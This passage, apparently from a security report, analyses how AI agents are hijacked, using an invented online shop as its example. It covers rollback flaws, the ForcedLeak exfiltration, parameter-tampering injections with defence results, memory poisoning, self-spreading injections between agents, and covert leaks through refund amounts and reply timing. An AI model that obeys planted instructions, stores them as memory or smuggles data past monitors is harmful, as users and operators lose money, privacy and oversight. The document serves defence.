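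Banks and other services often guard against duplicates by ignoring any request whose reference number they have seen before. This works for ordinary programs, which send the same number when they retry. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the restored model wrote a new number each time, so the simulated bank treated the second payment as a new one. They propose, but haven't built, a monitor that checks each new request against its own record of payments. The shop could get much of the same protection by having the payment service refuse a second refund for the same item, whatever number the agent supplies.

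Restoring can also leave a project's files and the agent's task history mismatched. Cline, for example, lets a user restore the files and keep the current history. If the agent has just fixed a security flaw and run the tests, the user could end up with the old, vulnerable files and a record that the tests passed. The agent might then publish those files without testing again.

Wu and colleagues looked for problems of this kind in 1,735 task runs across the five tools, restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint in each. In 67.2 per cent of runs, the checkpoint lacked something the agent still needed, which came back in a different version. In 28 per cent, the checkpoint itself combined parts from different moments. E2B had neither problem, because it saves a sandbox's files and running programs together. These runs contained no attacker, and many of the mismatches might do no harm. But when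 the researchers turned 30 of the problems into attacks, all of them succeeded.

### Does the agent go back too?

Undoing the damage may require both restoring the shop's files and clearing the agent's message history. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), which assumes that some injections will succeed, points out that resetting an agent's message history leaves every change it has already made in place. If the developer restores the website but keeps the conversation that contains the attacker's instructions, the agent may carry them out again.

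Some recovery systems deliberately keep some information when they restore an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that returns both the agent's context and its project files to an earlier checkpoint. The agent chooses the checkpoint and writes itself a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this approach completed more than continuing from the damaged state or starting again from scratch. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar system that keeps the agent's lessons and restores everything else.

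That is a good design for an agent that has made a mistake and is trying to correct it. A hijacked agent has no reason to ask for a rewind, and if it does, the attacker can dictate the note. After a hijack, a person or a separate program should therefore choose the checkpoint, and the agent should restart without its notes.

Memory that lasts from one session to the next needs its own rollback, because poisoned memory can otherwise survive a restore and start the hijack again. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit covers a single session and does not change information stored for the user or the whole application. ChronoMem saves a version of the agent's entire long-term memory each time it changes, so a user can return to one from before the attack.

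Running programs can also survive a rollback. *DeltaBox* notes that many agent tools undo only file edits and leave the programs in the sandbox running. A program the attacker started could then damage the restored files. E2B's snapshots include running programs, but restoring a snapshot taken after the hijack would also bring back the attacker's program.

Rollback doesn't cancel a token that the attacker has copied, so the shop has to revoke it at the service that issued it. If the shop restores the website first, the attacker can use the token to wreck it again. The guidance that Help Net Security summarises lists revoking credentials among the first steps in containing an attack, along with suspending the agent's sessions, blocking its outgoing traffic and disabling its tools.

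A restore can also bring back a credential that should no longer work. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore. In their own tests, they returned an agent to the moment after a manager had approved one deletion, then used the same approval to delete something else. This worked both times when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but never when the service kept its own list of used approvals. That list has to stay outside whatever the shop rolls back, or the restore will erase it.

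### Does undo encourage people to grant more access?

Patil and colleagues present undo as a way for agents to act with less human supervision. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for STRATUS, which can attempt ambitious repairs because it can reverse the ones that fail. Both approaches are reasonable for accidental errors, but neither team measured how much more access people grant when they believe they can undo the results.

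Extra access can cancel out the benefit of undo. Suppose a hijack would do £10,000 of damage, and undo fails one time in ten, leaving all of the damage in place. Undo then cuts the average loss per hijack from £10,000 to £1,000. If the owner responds by giving the agent enough access to do ten times as much damage, the average loss returns to £10,000 and the worst case rises from £10,000 to £100,000.

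It is safer for the shop to give the agent access only to things the shop has successfully restored in a drill. The developer could let her coding agent edit the product pages freely, with hourly copies kept in a separate account that the agent can't reach. She should still keep the customer records off that computer, because a backup can't undo a leak.

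## What harm can a hijacked agent do within its permissions?

A hijacked agent can do a lot of harm without exceeding its permissions. Suppose the online shop has another agent that can pay supplier invoices of up to £1,000 (the numbers are again invented). An attacker emails it a forged invoice for £800 of packaging. The agent's token is valid, it is allowed to pay invoices and the amount is under the limit, so the payment passes every check and the shop loses £800.

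Lampson described this problem in 1973, writing that an untrusted program can harm its customer even when a system prevents all unauthorised access, either by doing its work wrongly or by leaking the data it was given. He saw no general technical solution to the first problem short of certifying the program, and nobody can certify a model that an attacker controls.

Attackers seem to have realised that they can use the permissions an agent already has. In 2026, the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 software components, including *skills*, which are instruction files that an agent loads for particular kinds of job. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 26 per cent of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or a similar trick, and none ran code when a user installed them. Ox's research lead said, "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

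Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to write an instruction. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, started any of nine built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click and make the agent read the user's email.

### A trusted domain for five dollars

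Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Labs disclosed a flaw in it that they called ForcedLeak. Their account, reposted in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), describes the attack in four steps.

1. The attacker fills in a company's public enquiry form. Its description box accepts 42,000 characters, which leaves plenty of room for hidden instructions.
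2. An employee later asks the agent to answer the enquiry and draft a reply.
3. The agent follows the hidden instructions too, and looks up the email addresses of other people who have made enquiries. It has permission to read them.
4. It adds an image to its answer and puts those email addresses in the image's web address. Loading the image sends them to whoever runs the server.

Salesforce defended against the last step with a list of the domains from which its pages could load images. But the registration of one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. The domain was still on the list, so the defence let the data through to the researchers' server.

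Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The researchers demonstrated the leak themselves and didn't report any theft by criminals.

The expired domain is another case where a check approved a name but what the name referred to later changed. Salesforce could have caught this by regularly checking who owned each domain on its list. But the list also included Amazon's cloud hosting domain, where anyone can rent space, so data sent to an approved domain could still reach an attacker. OpenAI's link check would probably have worked better, because its public index wouldn't have contained a URL with freshly stolen emails in it.

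An attacker can also use a permitted service that its rightful owner still controls. In Commey's tests, two of the 74 attacks got past the ZTAC sandbox, both by sending a secret access key to a service on the allowed list. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, but one attack encoded the key differently and the other sent it in two halves, so the scan detected neither.

Commey had excluded such leaks from ZTAC's guarantee and added the two attacks to show where the guarantee ends. He writes that ZTAC "controls where data can go, not what it encodes". A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed that service for its work, so any sandbox would have had to allow the traffic. An attack counted as successful once the key reached the service. A real attacker would also have to read the key there, which is easy on a public forum and much harder on a supplier's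 private system.

### The right payment with the wrong details

A hijacked agent can also do what the user asked but get one detail wrong. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. An attacker plants a false "correction" to the bill. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right colleague, but pays the wrong amount.

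*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on 144 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a tool call containing the attacker's value, such as an account number. The table shows results for an agent running on the model Qwen3.6-27B.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
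|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| MELON | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| Spotlighting | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| DRIFT | 86.1% | 39.6% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 43.8% | 0.7% |

MELON and Spotlighting did badly because they are designed to stop injected text from giving the agent a new task, and here the agent is still doing the user's task. GPT-4o was harder to fool than Qwen, but without a defence it still used the attacker's value in 57.6 per cent of cases.

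CaMeL, which labels data by its source and checks policies before each tool call, let one attack in 144 succeed, but it completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. AuthorityFlow, the team's own system, uses the user's request to establish which information may determine each detail of a payment, and does so before it examines any proposed payment. For example, it might accept an account number from the bank's list of payees but not from a note attached to a transaction. It then traces each detail of the call to its source and blocks the call if that source wasn't allowed to determine that detail.

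That allows far more ordinary work, but a language model does much of the tracing and judging. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen with GPT-4o as the checking model, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.0 to 15.3 per cent, and with Llama 3.3 it rose to 24.3 per cent. They also say the checking model needs to be more robust against complex adversarial reasoning, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than in these tests.

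### Why following the data isn't enough

Wang and colleagues argue that no source is trustworthy for every purpose. If the shop's manager tells the purchasing agent to pay the amount on an invoice, the agent has to take that figure from the invoice, even though a stranger could have written it. A policy that refuses all untrusted data would block the payment, while an exception for invoices would let an attacker set the amount.

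*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* distinguishes *control-flow integrity* from *data-flow security*. An agent has control-flow integrity if the user's plan fixes which tools it calls, in what order and under what conditions. It has data-flow security if untrusted text can't manipulate the details of those calls or the answers that determine which branch of the plan it follows. Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

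An agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking needs a plan with many branches, because the planner can't see the screen. One branch might tell the agent to close any cookie notice that appears. An attacker can buy an advert that looks like a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website while still following its original plan. The researchers call this *branch steering*.

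A policy can at least restrict whom an agent emails, but a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The researchers therefore conclude that any defence against branch steering will be probabilistic. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw, and designed an attack to test each.

*The LLMbda Calculus* points out that systems that track information often relax their guarantee to stay usable, and that a reviewer must examine these exceptions most closely. In the shop's case, an obvious exception would be the body of an email. Tracking could guarantee that the agent sends one reply to one customer, but the attacker might still have written that reply.

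### Reports and code that somebody relies on

An agent that can't make payments can still cause a bad one by giving false information to someone who can. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that use skills, includes a task in which the agent checks invoices for fraud by comparing them with a list of suppliers and a list of purchase orders, then reports the suspicious ones. To get the agent to leave real fraud out of its report, the attacker plants a note claiming that somebody has already reviewed certain mismatched bank accounts and found them harmless. The attacker also alters a skill so that consulting the note looks like part of the normal procedure.

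The agent in this case reads and writes the files it should. A permission check can confirm that the report exists but not identify which lines are missing.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the missing protection *judgment integrity*, meaning that hostile text hasn't biased the agent's conclusions. The paper rates DRIFT as lacking it, along with TaskShield, a defence that checks tool calls against the user's task. It gives CaMeL its top rating for controlling the agent's instructions and the flow of data, but a correct sequence of tool calls can still produce a biased summary.

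To work out the most harm this could do, the shop has to look at how people and programs use the report. Suppose its accounts software holds back the invoices that the agent flags and pays the rest automatically. If a batch is worth £40,000, the shop could lose the full £40,000, even though the agent has no access to the bank account. If a manager approves each payment after checking the delivery, the possible loss depends on how well the manager checks.

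Code changes pose a similar problem. While building ZTAC, Commey found that a script could propose a typo fix, wait for a reviewer to approve it, and then add a backdoor before using the approval. He fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the change. But a reviewer can still approve a change that contained a backdoor from the start, and Commey accepts that ZTAC "cannot judge whether a commit is harmful" (a commit is a saved set of code changes).

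### Small acts that add up

Suppose the shop's support agent normally refunds £600 a day, and the payment service stops it at £1,000. An attacker could take £400 a day without triggering a refusal. That would come to £1,200 over the three days before the shop rebuilds the agent, or £36,000 over 90 days if he hijacked it again after every rebuild. The shop's £4,200 limit applies to one hijack, so the shop also needs a monthly cap to limit losses from repeated hijacks.

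Researchers seem to have studied this kind of patient attack much less than single attacks. The closest thing to an experiment is Commey's access key, which leaked in two harmless-looking halves. *Causality Laundering* (2026) considers an attacker who has the agent read a secret, pass it through several ordinary tools until its origin is hard to trace, and then send it out. It also notes that the agent can learn from refusals. If a database answers "access denied" for a real customer and "not found" for anyone else, "access denied" reveals that the person is a customer.

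Information can accumulate much faster than money. One way to assess this is to measure how much gets out instead of asking only whether anything does, an approach that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes as quantitative information-flow control. If an agent sends *n* messages a day and can choose among *k* versions of each, they carry at most

*n* × log₂ *k* bits a day.

The shop's agent sends up to 200 standard replies a day, each chosen from twelve. An attacker who submitted all the tickets could therefore receive up to 717 bits a day through the choice of replies. A UK mobile number has nine digits that vary, so encoding one takes about 30 bits, and the attacker could receive about 24 numbers a day.

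Refunds are worse. An agent making one every ten seconds could issue 8,640 a day, each between 1p and 22p, for a total of about £1,000. The amounts could encode nearly 1,300 phone numbers a day, or almost 3,900 over three days. At £10 for each customer exposed, the shop would lose almost £39,000, far above its £4,200 loss limit, even though the refunds would stay within the spending cap.

Lampson had the same concern about bills. An untrusted program's owner has to receive a bill, and the program could hide the customer's data in the amount. Lampson suggested restricting the bill's form so that it could carry only a few bits or tens of bits. To eliminate the leak, the customer would have to calculate the bill himself from published prices. The shop can do much the same by having the payment service set each refund to the item's price and refund each item only once, so that the agent can't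 choose the amount.

Lampson called the bill a *legitimate* channel because the program is supposed to communicate through it. Commey's two successful attacks also used legitimate channels. Covert channels, which nobody meant for communication, are harder to close. For example, the shop's agent could answer some tickets after one minute and others after two, and an attacker who had opened those tickets could read a message in the delays. Lampson suggested hiding such signals by having the surrounding system slow the program down or add fake activity. The shop's mail service could hold all replies and send them on the hour, but customers would wait longer, so the shop might reasonably decide to tolerate a small leak instead.

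Most systems that control information flow still leak at least one bit per run, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*, because an observer can see whether the program finishes. One bit reveals little, but if the shop starts a new agent for each of its 300 daily tickets, the leak could reach 300 bits a day, enough for about ten phone numbers.

### Which replies still depend on a model?

Defenders can reduce the harm from permitted actions in several ways. Some methods use ordinary software, whose output doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is. Others rely on a model's judgment, and the attacker may be able to fool that model as well.

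| Reply | Who or what decides | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower fields | Ordinary software | Any choice among the permitted values |
| Comparing details with trusted records | Ordinary software | A false request that matches the records |
| Checking an action's purpose | Usually a model | Text that persuades the checking model |
| Watching for odd patterns | Fixed thresholds or a trained detector | Attacks that resemble normal work |
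| Independent review | A person, a model or ordinary software | Whatever the reviewer misses |

According to an O'Reilly article, ordinary software should make the final decision, and asking a second model whether an action looks dangerous brings back the same vulnerability. A model may read an email and propose a payment, but software should check the amount and recipient against the company's own records, not against the email. If the payment service pays only suppliers already on file, at the account numbers on file, the attacker who forged the packaging invoice gets nothing. He could still make the agent pay a real supplier for something the shop never ordered, unless the software also checks for a matching order.

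A check on an action's purpose has to decide whether the action makes sense given what the user wanted. Users express their wishes in ordinary language, so the check nearly always needs a model, and AuthorityFlow uses one. The article is right that such a check can't guarantee a limit on harm, but it can still be worth having. Reducing successful attacks from 93 to 9 per cent would save the shop a lot of money in an average year, though the shop shouldn't lower its estimate of the worst case.

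Monitoring can use deterministic rules or a trained detector. A rule that raises an alarm after 50 refunds in an hour would catch the agent that leaks phone numbers in pennies. A trained detector can look for subtler signs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes one that monitors every tool call, including its details and the response, without interfering with the agent. A passive detector can shorten a hijack, but it can't stop the first bad payment, and an attacker who takes £400 a day may never look unusual.

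Independent review is the main protection against slanted reports and flawed code. The reviewer has to check the original documents, because a hijacked agent's summary of its evidence is as unreliable as its conclusion. A second model that reads the same planted note may make the same mistake. In the fraud example, ordinary software could do part of the review by comparing the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier's record.

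The shop can check a random sample when a check needs human judgement. Suppose the agent has left ten fraudulent invoices out of its report, and each unflagged invoice has a 10 per cent chance of being examined by the manager. She finds at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the attacker hides a single large invoice, she finds it only 10 per cent of the time, so she should check all the large ones and sample the rest. The agent mustn't choose the sample or know which invoices are in it.

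Some judgments, such as whether an email is an attempt at fraud, have no fixed form that software could check. For these, the O'Reilly article recommends letting the model decide but limiting the consequences by making the action reversible and requiring a person's approval above a certain amount. For instance, the shop could let its agent sort suspicious emails into a folder but not delete them. If a hijacked agent put a customer's complaint in the wrong folder, somebody could still find it.

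## What if the compromise outlasts the session or spreads to other agents?

The shop's £4,200 limit covers one hijack, and it holds only if the hijack ends when staff rebuild the support agent, which they do every three days. Suppose the agent keeps notes for later sessions, and the attacker makes it save a note that repeats his instructions. The rebuilt agent reads the note, treats it as trusted and follows the instructions again, without a new malicious ticket. There are about 122 three-day periods in a year, so the worst case over a year rises from £4,200 to about £512,000, although no single period exceeds the limit.

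A limit on the harm from one session applies to the next only if that session starts from material the attacker couldn't have written. Many agents keep material from earlier sessions, which may include the attacker's text, because their developers want them to learn from experience. That text can also reach other agents, in which case the total harm includes more than the shop's loss.

### Where an agent keeps what it will later trust

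| Store | What goes into it | When it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Facts, preferences and records of past jobs | When a later task seems related, or at the start of every session |
| Retrieval database | Emails and documents that software indexes for searching | When a later request resembles the text |
| Configuration and instruction files | Rules, start-up steps and skills | Whenever the agent starts or uses the skill |
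| Messages and shared files | Replies, reports and code | When another agent reads them |

Instruction files are probably the most dangerous of these. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active copies. OpenClaw adds its instruction files to the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, without checking who wrote them. If a stranger's message persuades the agent to edit one of these files, the stranger's text has the owner's authority in later sessions. Fei and colleagues describe a similar route in coding agents, where a project file that the agent can edit is loaded into the next session as a message from the user.

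### From a planted memory to a harmful act

*Memory poisoning* means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and later rereads. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives an example that shows its four stages.

1. **Write.** An attacker sends the user an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. Her assistant saves the address as a fact.
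2. **Dormancy.** Nothing happens, perhaps for weeks.
3. **Retrieval.** The user asks her assistant to email the colleague, and its memory supplies the false address.
4. **Action.** The assistant sends the message to the attacker.

The attacker does nothing after the first stage, because the user's own request sets off the theft.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an attacker's text can get into an agent's memory. The text may tell the agent to remember something. The agent may save the text under standing instructions to keep whatever seems useful. It may summarise a long conversation into its memory and keep the attacker's part. Or it may turn a finished job into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker added. The agent Hermes keeps refining such procedures and treats each error-free run as a sign that the steps are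 sound, so a malicious step can become harder to remove over time.

A compromise is harder to recover from when it stays dormant. The shop keeps its backups for 73 hours, which is long enough to recover from a three-day hijack. But if a false memory stays dormant for a month, every remaining backup will contain it.

Two earlier attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, showed that a poisoned memory could redirect an agent. Chu (2026) reports in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that MINJA got its text stored in 98.2 per cent of attempts. But Torres and colleagues object that these attackers could write to the memory directly or talk to the agent as a user. In their attack, GhostWriter, the attacker can only send messages such as emails. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored the planted text about 98 per cent of the time, and it affected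 a later task about 60 per cent of the time.

### How often does a planted memory work?

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes with their default settings on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They gave each agent a task that involved reading planted text. A second model then checked whether the attacker's instruction was in the agent's memory. If it was, they started a new session with a related request to see whether the agent would follow the instruction. In the table, "stored and followed" is the product of the two rates they reported.

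| What the attacker planted | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| An instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| A false fact, with no instruction | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
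| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

Both agents used the same model, so the large gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves things more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw only searches its memory when the agent decides to. These features help Hermes with long projects but also make it easier to poison.

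These rates may not hold for other models. Every new request was related to the planted memory, so the table doesn't show how often the subject would come up in an ordinary week.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents for longer. They planted one piece of text in the first task of a sequence, then gave the agent up to 34 more tasks of ordinary work. The table gives their results for five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. For the last column, a stronger model had improved the planted text through practice runs.

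| Memory system | Later tasks in which the planted text came back | Sequences with at least one later success | The same, with improved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

Four of the systems stored at least part of the text in memory nearly every time, and Mem0, which extracts facts and discards the rest, did so 61 per cent of the time. But when the memory system returned the original text, the agent acted on it in less than a quarter of cases.

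In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of work, agents generally followed the planted text less often as time passed. Agents using Letta were the exception, and still followed it in about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 tasks later. When Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, Letta's rate fell to zero, but agents using Memora still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45 per cent of sequences. An operator therefore can't choose a safe memory system from one test.

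Poisoned memories can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did and so create a second one. With A-MEM and the improved text, 63 per cent of the tasks in which the agent retrieved poisoned text included a copy that it had written later. Staff who delete the original entry may leave the copies behind.

### Have real attackers done this?

So far, most of the evidence on memory poisoning comes from researchers. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers aren't yet using the technique broadly. Dash and colleagues' list of cases includes attacks on Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock that security researchers reported. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of an assistant's memory for profit. That seems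 closer to dishonest advertising than to theft, but it suggests that someone already finds the method worth using.

There is less evidence for injections that spread by themselves. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites a September report in which OpenAI described injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. They emerged while OpenAI was training its models against attacks, and OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. The paper also cites a count of 506 posts containing injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count shows that people are trying to hijack agents in public, but it doesn't measure how many agents obeyed or passed the text on.

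### Injections that copy themselves

A self-propagating injection makes a hijacked agent pass the attacker's text to other agents. Researchers demonstrated this twice in 2024. Morris II spread through email assistants that indexed incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages. Prompt Infection spread between agents that messaged each other directly. Both demonstrations used experimental systems, but newer tests use software that people actually run.

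Zhang and colleagues set up unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. A hijacked agent tried to get another agent to add the attacker's text to its instruction file, either directly, through a web page or by recommending a malicious skill. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the text survived a restart and the second agent carried out the attacker's task, then spread the text in ordinary conversation.

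The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials with five models, and the rate ranged from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with Minimax-M2.5. Malicious skills worked best, at 82 per cent. In all of another 90 trials, the attacker's text was still in the instruction file after five restarts. The text also spread along chains of up to five agents, the longest the team tested. Chains were shorter when the agents had to write out the text themselves, because each rewording weakened it.

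The hijacked agent had up to three attempts to persuade each target, of up to eight exchanges each. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, because in a real chat group other messages would compete for the target's attention and a person might notice the strange request. Mixing agent products might not help much, though, since *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an injection that crossed between different products in chains of three steps.

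A compromise can spread even between agents that have no way to contact each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates offices and households in which everyone has a private OpenClaw assistant. One person's assistant reads a report containing an injection and saves the attacker's instructions in its memory. Later, its user asks for an unrelated document, and the assistant puts the instructions into it. The user sends the document to a colleague, whose assistant reads it.

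In tests on 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, the attacker's goal reached an average of 38 per cent of assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna and 98 per cent of those using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of 30 that started with three poisoned files, it reached between 60 and 100 per cent of assistants, depending on the model and the group.

That attack relied on the hijacked assistant sending each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a clean copy of the injection before the assistant shared it. A strict list of permitted addresses would block this step. The assistants would then have to reproduce the text from memory, which degrades it each time. The attack was also expensive to develop for the stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find a version that spread among assistants using Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then,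 about one attempt in five was reaching a second assistant.

### The spread as an epidemic

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people that each infected person infects. The same calculation works for hijacked agents. If each one reaches *k* others, and each of those becomes hijacked with probability *p*, then

*R* = *k* × *p*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hijacked agent reaches 20 others and each has a 10 per cent chance of being hijacked. Then *R* is 2, so the first agent produces two more on average, those produce four, and so on. After five generations, the expected total is

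1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63.

Now suppose that software outside the agents lets each one send only five messages. *R* falls to 0.5, each generation is on average half the size of the last, and the expected total is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

Cutting the messages to a quarter reduces the harm to far less than a quarter, because it brings *R*, the average number of agents each hijacked agent goes on to hijack, below 1. The outbreak then dies out, whereas with *R* above 1 it tends to grow until there are no agents left to hijack.

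But two is only an average. With the cap in place, the first agent hijacks no others 59 per cent of the time. About one outbreak in 20 hijacks more than five agents, and about one in 120 hijacks more than ten. A firm limit on the harm still depends on how many agents can reach each other.

The cap needed to stop the spread also depends on *p*, which the attacker can raise. If *p* rises from 10 to 30 per cent, five messages give an *R* of 1.5 and the outbreak grows again. At the 63 per cent that Zhang and colleagues measured, even two messages would be too many.

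The cap on messages has to cover the whole time until somebody cleans the agent, because five messages a day add up to 50 in ten days. It also has to count recipients, as a limit on emails does, because one post in a busy channel may reach hundreds of agents. Shared files are even harder to limit, since people can keep opening a file long after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

Zhang and colleagues estimate an *R* of 2.0 to 4.2 for OpenClaw, depending on the model. They measured the success rates but assumed each agent meets five others in each round of contact. In their projection, even if owners cleaned half the hijacked agents every round, 37 to 58 per cent would remain hijacked.

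*Share-Borne AI Virus* counts the contacts in its simulated groups instead of assuming them. Assistants hijacked early on passed the attack to an average of between 1.3 and 2.1 others. That average later fell below 1 because few clean assistants remained, an effect the simple calculation leaves out. More than half of the hijacked assistants infected no others, while the busiest fifth caused 69 per cent of the spread. In one run, a file was still hijacking new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Checking the most widely read files might therefore achieve more than putting the same cap on every agent.

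### Keeping the attacker's text out of memory

Filters designed for prompt injection miss many memory-poisoning attacks. PromptArmor did best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, catching 68 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless text. It caught 84 per cent of the attacks with more obvious signs, such as explicit instructions, but only 42.5 per cent of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help.

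An operator can also let the agent save less. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, combines stricter rules about what the agent may store with a check on each memory before the agent uses it. They report that it greatly reduced GhostWriter's success while leaving the agents nearly as useful. They tested it against their own attack, though, and an attacker who knew the rules could write text that satisfies them. Strict rules will also stop the agent from saving some things its user wanted it to remember.

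### Recording where a memory came from

Dash et al. and Kasabji both recommend recording the source of each memory. The record helps only if other software uses it to restrict how the assistant uses memories that came from untrusted text. For example, the software could let the assistant use a stranger's email to answer a question about what the stranger wrote, but not to decide where to send a confidential document.

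As in FIDES, the label has to stay with the information in every summary and copy. Even a correct label isn't always enough, because an attacker who can alter saved records could replay a genuine old message from the user. The system by Fei and colleagues therefore checks the order of messages as well as who sent them.

Colleagues usually announce new email addresses by email. If the assistant can't act on such a message, the user has to confirm the new address herself, even when the change is legitimate. Software that guesses the source of a memory also makes mistakes. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every memory planted by the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions.

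### Expiry and clean resets

Kasabji also recommends giving unverified memories an expiry date. This limits how long a false memory can last, but only if new memories based on it keep the original date. Otherwise, if an agent follows a 29-day-old memory and records what it did as a new memory, a 30-day limit starts again. The agent will lose true information, such as a customer's preferred delivery day, unless somebody confirms it in time.

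Restarting a hijacked agent doesn't return it to a clean state, as the 90 trials with OpenClaw showed. Staff have to clear or replace everything the agent could have written, including its memory, instruction files and skills, which also erases anything useful it had learned. Even then, the next poisoned file can hijack it again, so *Share-Borne AI Virus* warns that resetting one assistant's memory won't end an outbreak. Staff also have to clean the shared files.

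It is better to stop the agent from changing its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in OpenClaw. Written warnings in the instruction files lowered the attack success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. Blocking the attacker's commands stopped his task from running, but 70 per cent of the agents still spread his text, and their owners would have had little reason to notice. A sandbox that discarded the agent's file changes after each session stopped the attack in every trial, but it would also discard useful changes unless the owner saved them herself.

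Few owners seem to accept that trade-off. None of the 50 real-world configurations that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the researchers also collected complaints about OpenClaw's approval system, including one from an owner who loosened it because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

### What this means for the shop

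The shop's support agent doesn't need a memory. The shop can start a fresh copy for each ticket, with instruction files the agent can't change, and let it look up the customer's order in the database. But an attack can still persist in the database, because an attacker can leave text in a delivery note and wait for the agent to open the order again.

The agent may need to send 200 replies a day, so a cap of five messages would make it useless. But it can only choose from twelve standard replies, which have no room for an attacker's text, so another company's agent could read all 200 without receiving the injection. The web developer's coding agent has no such protection, because its job is to write new text that other programs and agents will read. The shop has to check that agent's files before anyone shares them.

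## Does limiting each agent limit the harm when many are hijacked at once?

An attacker can hijack thousands of agents without any of them passing the attack on, if they all depend on something the attacker can tamper with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company sells the online shop's support agent to 10,000 shops, all with the same refund limits. One hijack costs a shop at most £3,000 in refunds, so their combined loss is at most £30 million. A loss close to that is practically impossible if the hijacks are independent, but if one malicious document can hijack every agent that reads it, the shops could lose the full £30 million in three days.

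### What the agents have in common

*Correlated compromise* is the hijack of many agents by one cause.

| What the agents share | How one attack reaches many of them |
|---|---|
| A model | An injection that fools one copy will probably fool others |
| A tool server or add-on | Whoever controls it can put instructions into what every agent reads |
| A popular web page | Every agent that opens the page reads the same injected text |
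| A company that holds their credentials | A thief who steals its tokens can use them without fooling any agent |

Sharing a model is hard to avoid. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments.

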